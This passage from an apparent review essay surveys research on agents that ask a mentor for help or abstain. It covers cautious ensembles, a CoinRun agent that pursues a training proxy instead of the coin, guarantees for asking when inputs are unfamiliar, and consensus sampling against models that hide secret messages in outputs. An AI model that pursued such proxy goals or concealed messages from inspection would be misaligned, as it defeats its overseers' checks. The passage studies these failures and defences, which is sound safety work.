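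With very little data, the agent became less cautious, though we would expect a pessimistic agent to become more so. When rewards were noisy and it had only 600 training images, taking a worse case no longer made it ask for help more often, because the networks hadn't learned that asking reliably gave a reward of 0.25. With 6,000 images, taking a worse case increased asking even more than it did with the full set. The exact agent avoids this problem because its zero condition makes it hand over control without having to learn from rewards that deferring is safe.

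A driving task came closer to the valve example. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and the agent lost reward for hitting them. In testing, they appeared on the road, so the obstacles and the road were familiar but their combination was new. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed, while the cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that some of the networks had generalised the penalty from the roadside to the road.

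This is good evidence that an ensemble can respond to a new combination of familiar things. But the training data showed that obstacles were harmful, whereas the plant's records contain no accidents. The algorithm was also given an exact model of how each action would move the car, so only the rewards were uncertain. The plant requires allowing for uncertainty about what happens next, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues leave for future work.

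### An agent that asks after passing the coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In testing, it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. Another AI Safety Camp team had demonstrated this failure earlier. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization, because the agent stays competent but pursues something that coincided with the goal only in training.

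Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask an expert for help. The expert was a second agent trained on the test levels. They tried five measures of how uncertain the agent was about its next action, and set the thresholds for asking from values recorded in training. Over 1,000 levels, the agent always did better when it could ask for help than when it never asked, and the five measures did about equally well.

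But the agent asked mostly when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues then added a detector for unusual inputs, either in the raw image or in the agent's internal features. The detector did better than using the agent's uncertainty about actions, but only about as well as asking at random times.

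Random asking can work in CoinRun because the agent has many steps to get help before it passes the coin. If it asks on 10% of steps, it has a 65% chance of asking at least once in any ten steps. In the plant, opening both valves takes one step, so a controller that asked at random 10% of the time would open them without asking 90% of the time.

To find out how much better the timing of calls to the expert could be, Trinh and colleagues trained a separate program on the test levels to decide when the expert should act. This wouldn't be possible in a real deployment, where nobody has the test situations in advance. Given the raw image, the program called the expert on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never when it was absent. Given only the agent's internal features, it called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to call the expert near ledges,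 where coins often lay.

They conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin. In training, the agent could earn the reward just by running right, so the network didn't have to represent the coin. A detector can't pick up a change that its inputs leave out, whatever its threshold. The experiment used one network's confidence rather than disagreement within an ensemble, but the members of an ensemble would all make the same error if they had all learned to ignore the coin.

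In a notice with the same title as the paper, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2024) answers "mostly yes" to whether asking helps, but notes substantial weaknesses. That seems generous, since asking at random did as well as the best realistic method.

Here is how the novelty in each experiment compares:

| Experiment | What was new | How visible it was | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger's pendulum | States far from the expert's | Clearly visible in the angle and speed | Handed over at the edge of familiar states |
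| DistQL's grid | Stepping over the edge | A separate entry for each move | Never fell |
| Clothing and letters | Kinds of image | Usually obvious | Often asked for help |
| Driving | Familiar obstacles on a familiar road | Only in the combination | Slowed down |
| CoinRun | A familiar coin in a new place | A few pixels | Usually asked too late |

The driving and CoinRun tests both used new situations that looked familiar, but they gave opposite results. Learning about obstacles helped the driving networks during training, whereas learning about coins didn't help the CoinRun agent. In the plant, the controller has to take account of both valves to predict ordinary rewards, but learning that they interact wouldn't help it predict anything in its records.

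### Asking when the nearest example is too far away

A controller could also ignore its networks' predictions and ask for help whenever its situation is too far from every situation the mentor has dealt with. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove a guarantee for this approach without using a posterior.

In their model, each action $y$ in situation $x$ has a payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$, the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees the payoffs. It only learns what the mentor would do, and only when it asks. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

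The problem has no general solution, because an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps will have regret approaching 1 in some worlds. Suppose situations lie along a line with 100,000 short sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in any other. Each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in ten million steps has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 4 in a million, although the mentor would never cause one.

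Plaut and colleagues get around this with two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't catastrophic. Second, what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ limits how quickly safety can change with distance. The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers and occasionally asks for help at random to improve it. It also asks whenever its current situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the proposed action. Learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking when the distance is too large limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

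This rule suits the valve example. If valve A is open and the controller proposes to open B, the nearest example of opening B has A closed, so the controller asks the mentor. The distance to that example stays the same however many single-valve records the controller collects. But if the input contains only the pipe pressure, the distance can be zero, as it was for the conservative critic. The mentor's choice then depends on something missing from the input, so the theorem doesn't apply.

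Over $T$ steps with $n$ input features, the regret bound shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Features | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed for a 1% bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | A million |
| 2 | 25% | 10 billion |
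| 10 | 72% | $10^{42}$ |

The theorem shows that a safe agent can become self-sufficient without a Bayesian posterior, but the bound improves far too slowly for inputs with many features. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an existing detector of unusual inputs could measure the distance. CoinRun shows why this is risky: a detector using the agent's own features could give almost the same reading wherever the coin was.

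This agent doesn't try to earn reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to an agent that does, in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. On average, its reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero.

The 2025 guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and followed a separate path. If the agent ruins the plant, it keeps losing ground to a mentor whose plant still works. Cohen and Hutter's performance result compares the two from the agent's present situation, so an agent in a ruined plant would count as equal to its mentor. They need a separate safety theorem to rule out the ruin. But their agent can do better than its mentor, while the 2025 guarantee is only that the agent's performance will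 approach the mentor's.

### Abstaining when too few models agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, guard against a different danger, that some of the models may be unsafe. For example, an image generated by a model might contain a secret message that no inspection could reveal. Their algorithm takes $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them, not identified in advance, are safe. It works as follows.

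1. Pick a model at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Find the probability that every model gives to $y$.
3. Accept $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these, divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If it is rejected, try again, and abstain after $R$ failed rounds.

For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of producing one is at most $R$ times the average chance among the $s$ safest models. Nobody has to define the unsafe set, just as nobody has to define event $E$ for the pessimistic agent.

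Suppose three plant controllers choose between the valves, and the engineers set $s=2$:

| | Valve A | Valve B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Controller 2 | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Controller 3 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Average of the two lowest | 17.5% | 22.5% | 0% |

In each round, the algorithm opens A with probability 17.5% and B with probability 22.5%, and otherwise rejects the proposal. After five rounds, it abstains about 8% of the time and never opens both. Picking a controller at random would open both 30% of the time. With $s=1$ and a single round, the algorithm gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. This is the exact imitator's rule, except that the algorithm abstains where the imitator would ask a question.

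Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts, in an experiment they describe as a sanity check. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. With $s=2$, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four rounds. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The third source was also easy to detect, because it assigned a probability of 1 to its own image and 0 to any other.

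The algorithm is useful only if the safe models often produce the same outputs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the probability that it abstains after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' risk. For long pieces of text, the overlap may be so small that the algorithm almost always abstains. A controller with a handful of actions should abstain much less often. But the guarantee applies to each output separately, so the risk can build up over a plant's lifetime.

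*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant that abstains less. In one version, the algorithm tosses a coin after the last failed round and either abstains or returns a rejected output. With one round and the three controllers above, this cuts abstention from 60% to 30%, but the plant opens both valves 15% of the time instead of never. More rounds make opening both valves less likely.

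Consensus sampling requires enough models that already avoid the disaster, instead of a disaster hypothesis. If ten controllers all learned from the same records that opening both valves gives a reward of 0.8, they all open both, and the algorithm has no disagreement to act on.

One controller with the disaster hypothesis may not be enough either. Suppose it always opens one valve, while the other nine controllers always open both. With $s=1$, the algorithm always abstains. With $s=2$, it opens both valves with a probability of 50% each round, the average of the two lowest probabilities for that action. The probability that it opens both at least once in five rounds is 97%.
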